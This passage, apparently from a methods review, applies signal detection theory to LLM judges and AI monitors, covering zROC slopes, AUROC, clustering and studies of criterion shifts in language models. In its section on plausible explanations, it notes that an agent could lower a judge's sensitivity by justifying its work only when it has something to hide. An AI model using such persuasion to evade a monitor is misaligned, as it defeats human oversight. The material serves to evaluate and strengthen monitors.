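These intervals come from the curvature of the likelihood and assume that all 400 cases are independent. The slope is much less certain than the AUROC. With 50 positives and 50 negatives, its interval would run from about 0.44 to 1.15, too wide to show which class is more variable. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* also found that the spread was the hardest value to recover, using simulations of 240 signal and 240 noise ratings on a six-point scale for each of 100 sets of true values. The estimated spreads had a correlation of 0.89 with the true ones, compared with 0.96 for the means.

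The equal-variance model has one fewer parameter. Its best fit to the same counts has a d′ of 1.54 and an AUROC of 0.86, so AUROC alone shows no difference between the models. But twice the difference in log-likelihood is 7.6, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.006 in a likelihood-ratio test with one degree of freedom. The unequal-variance model also has the better (lower) AIC, by 5.6 points, where AIC is twice the number of parameters minus twice the log-likelihood. The models differ most at strict thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 2%, the equal-variance model predicts a detection rate of 31%, but the judge's actual rate was 44.5%.

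A general goodness-of-fit test would have missed the difference in spread. It tests for any mismatch between the equal-variance model and the counts, so it assesses the same discrepancy on four degrees of freedom and gives a p-value of 0.11. The direct comparison is more sensitive because it tests only for a difference in spread.

### Why not fit a line by regression?

Many researchers fit a straight line to the zROC points by ordinary regression. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), for example, estimates the slope and d_a for language models this way. For the invented judge, regression also gives a slope of 0.71. If three of the four negatives with a score of 6 had received a 5 instead, the regression slope would fall to 0.58, but the maximum-likelihood slope would fall only to 0.64.

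Regression gives the leftmost point as much weight as any other, although its false-alarm rate depends on a single transcript. The point also has more influence on the slope because it is far from the others. The hit rate and false-alarm rate are both estimates, and their errors are correlated across points because each point includes all the cases flagged at stricter thresholds. Regression assumes that only the vertical values contain error and that the errors are independent.

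Computing d_a after the fit can introduce another error. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) defines the slope in the usual way, as the standard deviation of noise divided by that of signal, but prints a formula for d_a in which the slope multiplies z(H) instead of z(F). That formula is correct only if the slope is defined as signal divided by noise. With the usual slope, it would give the invented judge a d_a of 1.69 instead of 1.51 at the threshold of 4.

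### Checking for a bend

The unequal-variance model predicts a straight zROC, and the invented counts fall closer to a straight line than real counts would. With six score levels, three degrees of freedom remain to test the fit. Evaluators can also fit a model from memory research that predicts a curved zROC, such as the mixture model, and compare its AIC with that of the unequal-variance model.

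Looking at the ROC plot is a poor substitute for fitting the model. *Concerns with the SDT approach to causal conditional reasoning* criticises researchers who judged the shape of ROC curves by eye and by regression. When the paper fitted the normal model to the same data, the model matched the curves that looked straight better than the ones with the bend it predicts.

The curve may also bend only in the part that matters most for a monitor. *Imagery* re-examines an old experiment in which people tried to detect faint signals, sometimes while imagining something. The zROCs were strongly curved at false-alarm rates between 0.5% and 2% and nearly straight above that, and the slopes of 0.70 and 0.55 come from the straight part. Using only the straight part is reasonable for comparing the two conditions, but it excludes the low false-alarm rates that a monitor's operator would mostly be interested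 in.

### Resampling tasks instead of transcripts

Test sets often contain several transcripts from the same task. If a judge misunderstands the task, it may get all of them wrong, so these transcripts provide less information than the same number from different tasks.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short answers to 15 science questions against lists of ten points. Thirty of the judge's outputs could not be parsed. They all came from three questions, two of which lost every answer. On the other 180 answers, the judge was wrong about 4.72% of the points. Resampling the 13 remaining questions gave an interval of 2.6% to 6.9% for this error rate, more than twice as wide as the interval from treating all 1,800 verdicts as independent.

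If clustering doubled the variance of the estimates for the invented judge, the interval for the slope would run from about 0.50 to 1.00, and the evidence for unequal spreads would be borderline. When a benchmark pairs each bad transcript with a benign one, as AutoMonitor-Bench does, both members of the pair should enter or leave the sample together.

### Bunched and tied scores

Judges rarely use the whole scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), judges rated chat responses, and their scores clustered near the top, tied often and changed with the random seed. Responses that people had preferred usually scored above 8 out of 10, but rejected ones scored only slightly lower. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) also found that judges compress the scale. For instance, Gemini's scores were 0.59 levels too low in the lowest band and 1.09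 levels too low in the highest.

Compressing the scores doesn't bias the slope if their order is preserved. A judge that scores from 0 to 100 but uses only 0, 10, 20, 75, 85 and 95 has six levels, and the model estimates where each threshold lies on the scale of evidence. An evaluator should drop unused values and merge levels that contain only a few cases. *Parsimonious estimation of signal detection models from confidence ratings* describes a way to avoid estimating every threshold separately, by placing them at regular positions that two parameters shift and stretch. This makes sense when the raters are people with limited patience, but it would be a poor fit for a judge whose scores cluster heavily on round numbers.

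Ties cause the harm, because once the judge has given two cases the same score, no analysis can recover which was more suspicious. Ties also limit which thresholds an operator can choose. The invented judge has no threshold with a false-alarm rate between 0 and 2%, so nobody could certify it for a rate of 1% without choosing a threshold that detects nothing.

Refusals are a separate problem if the evaluator records them as middling scores, as Storf and colleagues did. If there are more than a few refusals, the evaluator should fit the model with and without them.

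Changing the prompt may spread the scores out. *Taming Variability* (2025) shows its judge how to use a scale from 0 to 100 by giving it three worked examples, with low, middling and high scores. In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), agreement between judges and people was highest on a scale from 0 to 5, and changing the scale had more effect than changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) had one judge score identical responses on thirteen scales that differed in width, starting point and boundaries. The same design would show whether a monitor's slope depends on the scale. If the slope reflects the evidence, it should stay the same when the scale changes.

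### Getting more than yes or no

A judge that answers only yes or no gives one point, which can't determine the slope. If the invented judge had said "yes" at scores of 4 and above, its evaluator would know only that H is 0.705 and F is 0.14. Assuming a slope of 1 gives a d_a of 1.62, and assuming 0.5 gives 1.37. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger recommend reporting both values in research on airport baggage screening, where slopes are usually between 0.5 and 1. For an untested monitor, a slope of 2 is also possible and gives a d_a of 1.71.

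Asking the judge to be stricter or more lenient would provide a second point, but the new instruction might also change what the judge notices. In *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) checked for the same problem in people. They told 31 screeners to pass a bag only if they could recognise every object in it as harmless. Eye tracking showed that this instruction did not change how often the screeners looked at the prohibited item, but ten of them barely changed how many bags they rejected.

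Token probabilities are a better source of scores. Just before a language model writes its verdict, it assigns a probability to each possible next token, or piece of text. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that mean "yes" and divides by the total for "yes" and "no". This gives a continuous score, which the verdict reduces to "yes" or "no". The method needs an interface that reveals the probabilities, and a commercial one may list only the 20 most likely tokens. If the model reasons before it answers, the score will probably be close to 0 or 1 most of the time, because the reasoning has already settled the verdict.

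The same approach works for numerical scores. Suppose a judge gives one transcript a 60% chance of a 3 and a 40% chance of a 4, and another a 90% chance of a 3 and a 10% chance of a 4. The most likely score is 3 for both, but the expected scores are 3.4 and 3.1. *TrustJudge* (2025) proves in general that a single discrete score can hide such differences and that a score based on the whole distribution can preserve them.

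If no probabilities are available, an evaluator can run the judge many times on each transcript and average the results. This produces a better monitor, not just a finer measurement of the old one. Suppose that randomness in the judge contributes 0.4 to both the negatives' variance of 1 and the positives' variance of 2, and that differences between transcripts contribute the rest. With the means 1.85 apart, averaging over many runs raises the AUROC from 0.86 to 0.89. The slope falls from 0.71 to 0.61, because removing the same amount of variance from both classes reduces the negatives' spread proportionally more. The new figures apply only if the deployed monitor also averages over many runs.

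### How pooling distorts the slope

Pooling easy and hard cases can create a difference in spread where there was none. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* gives an example in which every distribution has a standard deviation of 1. The negatives have a mean of 0, while half the positives have a mean of 3 and half a mean of 1. Fitting the model to the pooled data gives the positives a mean of 1.88 and a standard deviation of 1.32 (a slope of 0.76), and more data would make these estimates more precise without correcting them.

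Averaging hit and false-alarm rates across people with different thresholds can also make d′ too low. In a second example, two people both have a d′ of 1, but one has a threshold at 1.5 and the other at 0. Their average rates give a d′ of 0.76.

Pooling ratings across people and arguments had misled researchers who study how people judge logical arguments. The pooled ratings produced asymmetric ROC curves, which seemed to rule out equal variances. When the paper's meta-analysis allowed for differences between people and between arguments, the equal-variance model described the ratings well.

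The mix of tasks can raise or lower a monitor's AUROC and can also change the slope. Suppose that a judge has a d′ of 2 on both coding and email tasks, with equal spreads, but scores everything in the email tasks one standard deviation higher. If the positives and the negatives are each split evenly between the two tasks, pooling lowers the AUROC from 0.92 to 0.90 and leaves the slope at 1. If all the positives come from the email tasks and the negatives are still split evenly, the AUROC rises to 0.95 and the slope to about 1.1, because the judge's higher scores for email tasks now help separate positives from negatives.

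Zhu found that test material similarly affects KR-20, which measures how consistently the items on a checklist rank the answers. In Zhu's simulations, KR-20 could take any value from 0.01 to 0.68 for a judge with a fixed error rate of 4.72%, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality.

An evaluator can fit each task separately if each has enough cases. Sterchi and colleagues point out that evaluators should not average the slopes directly, because steep ones count too much. For example, slopes of 0.5 and 2 are mirror images, but their mean is 1.25. Converting them to angles before averaging gives a slope of 1. If each task has few cases, a hierarchical model is better because it pulls uncertain slopes towards the overall average.

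The pooled curve is still the right one for an operator who applies a single threshold to all tasks, as long as the test set has the same mix of tasks as the deployed system.

### Testing the measures by simulation

Levi, Danino, Rotello and Goshen-Gottstein tested how often common measures show a difference in sensitivity that doesn't exist. They simulated people rating old and new items on a six-point scale in two conditions. The memories were identical in both conditions, but the thresholds were stricter in one, so a paired t-test at the 5% level should find a difference in sensitivity in only 5% of experiments. They ran 10,000 simulated experiments for each of 1,962 combinations of settings, with 25, 50 or 100 people and 64, 128 or 256 trials per condition.

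They tested five measures. Three of them (d′, H − F and A′) use only the middle threshold. A′ estimates the area under the curve from that single point, which implies a particular shape of curve, although researchers often call the measure assumption-free. The fourth measure is the area under straight lines joining the five ROC points. The fifth is d_a, for which they estimated each person's slope by regression from at least three points and averaged it over the two conditions.

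The data came from four models of memory: normal distributions with equal spreads, normal distributions with unequal spreads, a threshold model, and the dual-process model. The false-positive rates were as follows:

| Source of the data | d′ | A′ | H − F | Joined-up area | d_a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal spreads | about 5% | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to about 100% | about 5% |
| Unequal spreads | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to about 100% | about 5%, with exceptions |
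| Threshold model | up to 100% | up to 100% | about 5% | up to about 100% | usually above 5% |
| Dual process | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to 100% | up to about 100% | usually about 5% |

False-positive rates were highest with many people and many trials. With unequal spreads, 100 people and 256 trials, d′ gave a false positive every time. The joined-up area did best when the thresholds moved only a little, but when they moved by 0.7 standard deviations, its false-positive rate was always above 5%.

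d_a failed in several situations. Under the threshold model its error rate rose with the number of people, as expected, because that model has no normal distributions. Under the dual-process model it reached about 16% when people recollected 56% of the old items. Even with normal distributions, it reached about 10% with unequal spreads, 100 people and only 64 trials per condition, because the slope estimates were poor. Its error rate could also rise when strict thresholds left many people with fewer than three usable points.

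The last failure is the most relevant to monitors, because a good monitor gives few innocent transcripts a high score. An evaluator who fits each task separately, with a few dozen transcripts per task, would have the same problem. Maximum likelihood would probably help, since it makes better use of sparse counts than regression does, but Levi and colleagues did not test it here. They did try fixing the slope at a typical value, 0.8, but this worked only when the true ratio of the spreads was exactly 0.8.

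The measure d_a assumes normal distributions, so its good performance on them was expected. It also usually did well on dual-process data, which is better evidence that it can work when its model is somewhat wrong. Levi and colleagues did not measure how often d_a misses a real difference, and their simulated people all had the same memory. They also averaged the slopes of the two conditions. That is reasonable for one monitor under two prompts, but two different monitors each need their own slope.

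Real data from the baggage screeners provide a check. When the 21 screeners who responded to the instruction became more lenient, their d′ for unfamiliar prohibited items fell from 1.63 to 1.27 (p = 0.002). Their d_a, calculated with a slope of 0.6 from earlier studies, fell only from 1.28 to 1.19 (p = 0.38). In a second experiment, 122 screeners gave confidence ratings, and their average slope, estimated by maximum likelihood, was 0.54.

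Older yes/no results can still help show whether a change of threshold explains the difference between two conditions. If one condition has both a higher detection rate and a lower false-alarm rate, a threshold change can't be the whole explanation. If both rates and d′ rise, a threshold change is also an unlikely explanation as long as the slope is below 1, because relaxing the threshold would then lower d′. In AutoMonitor-Bench, both rates and d′ rose when Qwen3-14B had to quote evidence. If the slope is above 1, some of that improvement could come from the threshold.

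### Does the objection to the area apply to AUROC?

Levi and colleagues' result does not necessarily count against AUROC, the most common measure of monitors, even though the AUROC of a set of scores is the same calculation as the joined-up area. The problem comes from joining the points with straight lines. The true curve bulges above these lines, so the calculation misses some area, and how much it misses depends on where the points are.

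Joining the invented judge's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.849, while the fitted curve has an area of 0.858. If the judge became stricter and all five thresholds moved up by 0.7 standard deviations, the area under the joined points would fall to 0.838, but the fitted curve would stay the same. This drop of 0.011 is small, but a large enough experiment would reliably detect it. With fewer levels, the area under the joined points falls further below that of the fitted curve. If the judge answered only yes or no, with "yes" at 4 and above, the area would be 0.78.

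A probe with a continuous score has hardly any ties, so almost no area is missing. Making it stricter by subtracting a constant from every score doesn't change the order of the cases, so the AUROC stays the same. The objection applies again if the probe's outputs are rounded, or if many of them are so close to 1 that the computer stores them as 1. Saving the logits usually prevents this.

Comparing a probe with a coarse judge by AUROC therefore puts the judge at a disadvantage. Whether this is unfair depends on the purpose of the comparison. The fitted curve better reflects how much evidence the judge extracts from a transcript, but an operator who has only the six scores can't use the points on the curve that fall between their thresholds.

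## Language models measured as signal detectors

According to signal detection theory, an observer's threshold can move while sensitivity stays the same. Psychologists test this on people by changing the rewards for hits or the penalties for false alarms. In 2026, several researchers tried similar manipulations on language models by changing how randomly the models picked words, stating a base rate in the prompt, or adding a vector to the models' activations. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, gave judges plausible explanations for the answers they were judging.

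### What counted as a signal

None of these experiments asked a model to detect misbehaviour:

| Study | What the models did | Positives | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLMs as Signal Detectors* | Answered trivia questions | The model's correct answers | Average log-probability of the answer's tokens |
| *Represented but misread* | Judged whether a person or an AI wrote a German text | AI-written texts | Log-odds of the answer "AI" |
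| *Sensitivity or Criterion?* | Decided whether using a tool would be wise | Cases where the tool helps | Yes or no |
| Cai and colleagues | Judged a proposed answer to a question about an image | Correct answers | Four-point verdict, reduced to accept or reject |

The trivia experiment is the furthest from monitoring. Its models always produced an answer, so they never faced a trial without a signal. Jon-Paul Cacioli, who ran it, counted correct answers as signal and wrong ones as noise. The theory then describes how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. If correct answers vary more in confidence, we can't infer from that whether sabotage varies more in suspicion score than honest work does. The other three experiments are closer to monitoring because their models had to read a case and classify it.

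### Does temperature act as a threshold?

A language model computes a number z for each possible next token, and the temperature T controls how it turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Raising a language model's temperature spreads probability more evenly across tokens without changing their underlying scores, so it might work like changing the rewards in a human experiment. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, Cacioli tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each answered 8,000 questions at each of seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 trials. Before collecting the data, he predicted that between temperatures of 0.1 and 1.0 the AUROC would stay within about 0.016 while the criterion moved.

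The prediction failed. On TriviaQA, the larger of the two question sets, the results at the lowest and highest temperatures were as follows:

| | AUROC at 0.1 | AUROC at 2.0 | c at 0.1 | c at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.74 | 0.81 | −2.85 | −2.07 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.62 | 0.76 | −2.88 | −2.56 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.75 | 0.86 | −2.51 | −1.43 |

Cacioli's explanation is that temperature changes the model's answer as well as its confidence. In a hearing test, changing the rewards doesn't change the tone that the person hears. Raising a model's temperature may change its answer, so the positives and negatives are no longer the same cases. The base model's accuracy fell from 59% to 34% over this range. Many of the new errors probably came from sampling unlikely words. Such errors are easy to spot from their low probability, so a higher AUROC doesn't mean that the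 model had more information.

The measured criterion, c, also has little to do with any decision by the model, because no model in this experiment accepted or rejected anything. Cacioli divided the log-probability scale into 20 equal-width bins and kept the edges fixed across temperatures. If a change in temperature shifts all the log-probabilities relative to those edges, c changes.

The bins may have produced part of the rise in AUROC. At low temperatures, most answers fell into a few bins, so the area under the joined-up points was probably too small. Cacioli later reanalysed the same trials in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*. At a temperature of 1.0, Mistral's AUROC was 0.86 instead of 0.71 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct's was 0.83 instead of 0.77, while the base model's hardly changed.

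The second analysis also included Gemma 2 and used bins that held equal numbers of answers at a temperature of 1.0. It measured the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the log-probability removes, from 0 to 1. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, this share varied by less than 0.03 for the three instruction-tuned models and by 0.10 for the base model. So the evidence that temperature changed sensitivity is good for the base model but weak for the other two original models.

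### Two checks on sensitivity

If d_a measures what a model can tell apart, a different task should give a similar value. Cacioli gave each model 2,000 of the trivia questions as four-option multiple choice and converted the share of correct answers to d′. The results were 3.31 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 2.85 for Mistral and 1.91 for the base model. The d_a values from log-probabilities were all lower, at 1.39, 1.97 and 1.45 respectively, and ranked the models differently.

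The check failed, but the result is not a strong refutation. Llama-3-8B-Instruct chose correctly 97.5% of the time, and that close to 100%, a small change in accuracy changes d′ a lot. Picking the right answer from a list is also a different skill from judging whether one's own answer is right. Across five subject areas, the two measures rose and fell together in all three models, but five points were too few for statistical significance.

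For the other check, Cacioli computed the log-probability of fixed answers, so that temperature couldn't alter them. d_a was about zero when he compared correct answers with the model's own wrong answers, and between 1.7 and 3.4 when he compared them with wrong answers drawn at random. A model's own mistakes are fluent by its standards, so it assigns them about the same probability as correct answers. Only the negatives differed between the two comparisons, so a d_a or an AUROC always describes a scorer together with a particular set of cases.

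### Slopes that depend on the bins

Cacioli's first paper reports zROC slopes below 1 in all 42 combinations of model, question set and temperature, which would mean that confidence varies more for correct answers than for wrong ones. The slopes of the two instruction-tuned models were well below the 0.8 typical of human recognition memory.

The paper also contains a second estimate of the same ratio, from a maximum-likelihood fit of the unequal-variance model, and the two often disagree. The table compares them with the slopes from the later analysis, all for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0:

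| | Regression, equal-width bins | Maximum likelihood, equal-width bins | Regression, equal-count bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

Cacioli took the disagreement as a sign that the scores are not normally distributed, which may contribute, but the last column suggests a simpler cause. For both Llama models, the maximum-likelihood estimate agrees with the slope from well-filled bins. The regression slope, which thinly filled bins can distort, differs from both. For Mistral, both early estimates look too low. Its d_a of 1.97 in the first paper also implies an AUROC of 0.92, but the measured value was 0.71. In the second analysis, the implied and measured AUROCs agree.

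The change of method reverses the conclusion for the base model, whose wrong answers now vary more than its correct ones. Gemma 2 had a slope of 0.99 on TriviaQA and 1.18 on the other question set. After Cacioli corrected the labels, the slopes on TriviaQA still ranged from 0.78 to 1.18. So the claim that language models have slopes below 1 does not hold, even for this task.

In the first study, an automatic scorer had marked many correct answers as wrong, often because the model had added extra words. This affected some models more than others because some are wordier, although Cacioli had argued that it affected all conditions equally. The second version of *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* had reported that less accurate models had more informative confidence, with a perfect inverse ranking (a correlation of −1.00). With corrected labels, the correlation was −0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.00 on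 the other question set, and Cacioli withdrew the claim. People who checked a sample found that 18% of the answers the corrected scorer still rejected were right.

### Why meta-d′ does not apply here

Psychologists have a standard way to test whether people's confidence makes full use of their evidence. They calculate d′ from the yes/no answers, and then meta-d′, which is the d′ that an ideal observer would need to produce the same pattern of confidence ratings. If the ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 1, confidence reflects all the evidence behind the answers. If the ratio is lower, confidence reflects only some of it.

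The first version of Cacioli's second paper applied the ratio meta-d′/d′ to language models. Cacioli withdrew that analysis in the second version, from July 2026, and did not restore it in the third. The ratio requires a choice between two alternatives and a confidence rating for that choice. A model that answers a trivia question in its own words makes no such choice. Researchers can force the calculation by treating "correct" and "incorrect" as the two alternatives, but then d′ and meta-d′ both come from the same table of correctness against confidence, so their ratio is close to 1 by construction. Any departure from 1 reflects unequal spreads. In Cacioli's data, the ratios ranked the models almost exactly as the zROC slopes did, with a correlation of 0.95.

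The same objection applies to a probe that outputs only a score, but not to an LLM judge that first outputs a verdict on whether the AI misbehaved and then a confidence rating, since those are the two outputs needed.

### Base rates, answer order and cautious prompts

*Represented but misread* tests the theory most directly. Jochen Laubrock asked six base models and their post-trained versions, all with 4 to 12 billion parameters, whether German texts came from a person or an AI. Some prompts stated that 20% of the texts were AI-written, others 50% or 80%. Laubrock also switched the order of the two possible answers in the prompt. Neither change gives the model any information about a particular text, so both should move only the criterion.

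Laubrock compared the 20% and 80% prompts in 72 pairs of tests. In 48 of them, the model needed less evidence to answer "AI" when the prompt gave the higher figure. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer under both prompts, so the measured criterion could not shift. Over all 72, the criterion shifted by an average of 1.19, while d′ changed by an average of 0.14, sometimes up and sometimes down. Switching the order of the answers moved the criterion by 0.78 and d′ by 0.16.

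The changes in d′ are small, but not all of them are due to chance. The 95% interval for the change excluded zero in 28 of the 72 comparisons, compared with about four expected by chance alone. The model's answers varied enough under both prompts in 14 comparisons. The criterion changed reliably in all 14, and d′ changed reliably in three.

Laubrock calculated d′ as √2 times z(AUROC), which is the formula for d_a, so the measure doesn't depend on equal spreads or on the model's threshold. This makes the test fairer than one based on yes/no answers, but the study did not estimate slopes.

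The individual scores show where the separation breaks down. If a stated base rate adds the same amount to every text's log-odds, the texts' order and the AUROC stay the same, but an uneven shift can change which text looks more suspicious. By Bayes' rule, raising the stated base rate from 20% to 80% should add ln 16, or 2.77. The base models added only 0.18 to 1.40 on average, but nearly the same amount to every text. Five of the six post-trained models overreacted, with average shifts of 3.67 to 10.93, and the shift could differ greatly between texts.

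The shift also depended on how the base rate was worded. In the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B, it fell from 10.65 to 5.61 when the sentence named the share of human texts first. An operator with access to a judge's log-odds would do better to leave the base rate out of the prompt and add the correction to the score.

Asking for caution worked less well than stating a base rate. In *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, a system prompt that asked for conservative answers moved the criterion by at most 0.11 and lowered d_a by 0.11 to 0.25. It also made the two instruction-tuned models refuse 8% and 11% of the questions. Cacioli concludes that the prompt disrupted the models' processing instead of cleanly shifting their criterion.

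### When the answer hides what the model knows

In Laubrock's pilot study, Claude Opus 4.6 showed good sensitivity but an extreme criterion. It labelled at most 16% of the AI-written chat messages as AI under any of the five prompts. Yet its confidence ratings ranked AI messages above human ones with an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Someone who looked only at the verdicts would have concluded that it could hardly recognise AI text.

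GPT-5.4-mini tended to rate human messages as more AI-like than AI messages, and its confidence ratings had an AUROC of 0.20 to 0.34. Changing the threshold cannot correct this reversed ranking, which several of the open models also showed.

The open models' activations contained information that their answers didn't use. Linear probes on the activations separated held-out human and AI texts with a median d′ of 1.35 for short chat messages and 3.70 for textbook summaries. Post-training lowered the d′ of the answers by 0.34 on average. When Laubrock put 16 labelled examples in the prompt, d′ rose reliably in 8 of 11 tests on the chat messages and in 4 of 6 on the summaries. The theory predicts this, since examples show the model which features matter.

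### Moving the criterion inside the model

A criterion is hard to compare between tests because it depends on the mix of cases. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* gets round this with questions whose evidence a rule can calculate. Each question describes an object whose state v is some number of steps away from normal, and a tool that would move it by a known number of steps, m. The evidence for using the tool is the improvement it would bring:

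ΔU = |v| − |v + m|

A very dry room has v = −2. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture gives ΔU = 2 − 0 = 2, so the correct answer is yes. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three gives ΔU = 2 − 5 = −3, so the answer is no. For each of 44 open models, the researchers fitted a curve to the share of yes answers:

Pr(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp[−a(ΔU − τ)])

The steepness a measures sensitivity, and the crossing point τ, where the curve reaches one half, measures the criterion. A model with a positive τ acts too rarely. (The steepness a is sometimes called a slope, but it is not a ratio of spreads like the zROC slope. The curve has no parameter for unequal spreads.)

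The models' share of yes answers jumped between ΔU = −1 and ΔU = 0 and was flat on either side, so they did not treat the evidence as a matter of degree. No model said yes reliably more often at ΔU = 3 than at ΔU = 1. In 9 of the 21 models with a well-determined criterion, the share of yes answers never reached one half, so their τ is extrapolated from the fitted curve. τ also has a correlation of 0.999 with c/d′, so two models with the same c will have different values of τ if one is more sensitive. The researchers therefore rely only on the sign and rank of τ.

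Some of the models' apparent reluctance to act was a bias toward the word "no". The researchers tested for this by reversing the question so that "no" meant "act", for example by asking whether using the tool would be a mistake. For three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, the positive τ came mainly from the bias toward "no". The other 12 models tested were still biased against acting after the researchers accounted for any such word bias. Reversing the question would also test for word bias in a judge that answers yes or no.

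The researchers then tried to move the criterion directly by steering. They found a direction in the activations that separated a model's yes answers from its no answers, and added a vector along it while the model ran. On When2Call, a benchmark about whether to call a tool, steering moved all five models towards acting, lowering c by 0.03 to 0.52. This is weak evidence for the theory, because the researchers chose only among steering strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value. In a larger set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only 4 of those also passed both controls for whether the direction was specific.

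Their next experiment is more convincing. They trained four models to imitate their own steered copies, so that the new criterion was in the weights and no steering was necessary. On held-out questions, τ and a changed as follows:

| | τ before | τ after | a before | a after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.33 | −2.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.88 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 2.17 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
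| Mistral-Small-24B | 3.47 | 0.19 | 0.59 | 0.42 |

None of the changes in a was significant, although the data could not rule out a meaningful change for Qwen3-8B and Mistral. The better evidence comes from six other benchmarks that were not used in training. On these, c moved towards acting in all 23 cases that the researchers could score. On the five benchmarks where they could calculate an AUROC from the answer probabilities, it changed by less than 0.02. This is good evidence that the models could tell the cases apart as well as before, and unlike d′, AUROC requires no assumption about spreads.

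Training on correct labels, by contrast, raised sensitivity (a) by 0.5 to 1.2 and brought τ close to zero. Some of the change in τ would follow from the higher sensitivity alone, since τ behaves like c/d′. The gain in sensitivity did not carry over to the other benchmarks.

None of this is necessary if an operator can read the probabilities of the answer tokens. The researchers also added a constant to the score of one answer token, using 50 labelled examples to choose the constant. This change of threshold did as well as steering in 19 of 20 cases.

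### Plausible explanations

A misbehaving AI may also argue that its work is fine. Cai and colleagues studied a milder version of this problem. They showed 14 judges an image, a question about it and a proposed answer, and asked whether the answer was correct. Of the 180 answers, 96 were wrong. Sometimes the answer came with an ordinary justification, sometimes with a chain of thought, and sometimes with an argument built on one of 41 persuasion techniques.

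If we treat wrong answers as the positives, as a monitor would, the average rates were:

| | Wrong answers rejected (H) | Correct answers rejected (F) |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 42.4% | 23.3% |
| Ordinary justification | 29.7% | 12.6% |
| Chain of thought | 28.6% | 11.7% |
| Persuasive argument | 29.9% | 12.6% |

The judges became more accepting of right and wrong answers alike. The criterion moved towards acceptance by 0.39 for justifications and persuasive arguments and by 0.45 for chains of thought. The average d′ rose by 0.04 to 0.09, with intervals that included zero. Deliberate persuasion was no more effective than an ordinary justification. Overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, so a developer who tracked only accuracy would not have noticed that more than a quarter of the detections were lost.

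Ordinary justifications could still have reduced the judges' sensitivity by nearly a third. The average rates without explanations give a d′ of only about 0.54, and the interval for the change in d′ with ordinary justifications runs from −0.16 to 0.26. Changes in d′ also varied by judge. With chains of thought, Gemma 3-27B's d′ rose by 0.66 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's fell by 0.29. Each judge's d′ has a standard error of roughly 0.2, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

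The formula for d′ assumes that the two distributions have equal spreads, so the interpretation of these results depends on the true zROC slope. In z units, each of the three explanation conditions lies on a line through the no-explanation condition with a slope of about 0.8. If that were the true slope, the explanations would have left sensitivity unchanged, and the small rise in d′ would come from the move to a stricter threshold for rejection. If the true slope were 0.5, a threshold change alone would have raised d′ by about 0.2, so the smaller rise that Cai and colleagues found would mean that sensitivity fell. Averages over 14 judges can't determine the true slope. But the judges gave verdicts on a four-point scale, so the researchers could have estimated a slope for each judge instead of reducing the verdicts to accept or reject.

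We also can't tell from the criterion shift whether the judges lowered their standards or the justifications added the same amount of apparent support to every answer. The two are mathematically identical as long as every answer comes with a justification. If only the wrong answers come with one, sensitivity drops. When we take H from the answers with justifications and F from the answers without them, d′ falls from 0.54 to 0.20. An agent could therefore make the judges less sensitive by justifying its work only when it had something to hide.

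Telling the judge to be strict is an unpredictable remedy. When judges read persuasive arguments, an instruction to decide conservatively raised the share of wrong answers rejected by 22.7 percentage points for Gemma 3-12B but lowered it by one point for InternVL3.5-8B.

### Which manipulations leave sensitivity alone?

| Manipulation | Study | Change in criterion | Change in sensitivity | Separate? |
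|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 | *LLMs as Signal Detectors* | 0.3 to 1.1 on TriviaQA | AUROC up by 0.07 to 0.15, perhaps partly because of the bins | No |
| Cautious system prompt | *LLMs as Signal Detectors* | At most 0.11 | d_a down by 0.11 to 0.25 | No |
| Stated base rate from 20% to 80% | *Represented but misread* | 1.19 on average | d′ up or down by 0.14 on average | Mostly |
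| Order of the answers | *Represented but misread* | 0.78 on average | d′ up or down by 0.16 on average | Mostly |
| Steering | *Sensitivity or Criterion?* | 0.03 to 0.52 | d′ kept within 25% by design | Weak evidence |
| Training on a steered copy | *Sensitivity or Criterion?* | τ down by 1.0 to 4.4 | AUROC on other benchmarks within 0.02 | Yes |
| Training on correct labels | *Sensitivity or Criterion?* | τ moves close to zero | a up by 0.5 to 1.2 | No |
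| Plausible explanations | Cai and colleagues | 0.39 to 0.45 | d′ up by 0.04 to 0.09 on average | On average |

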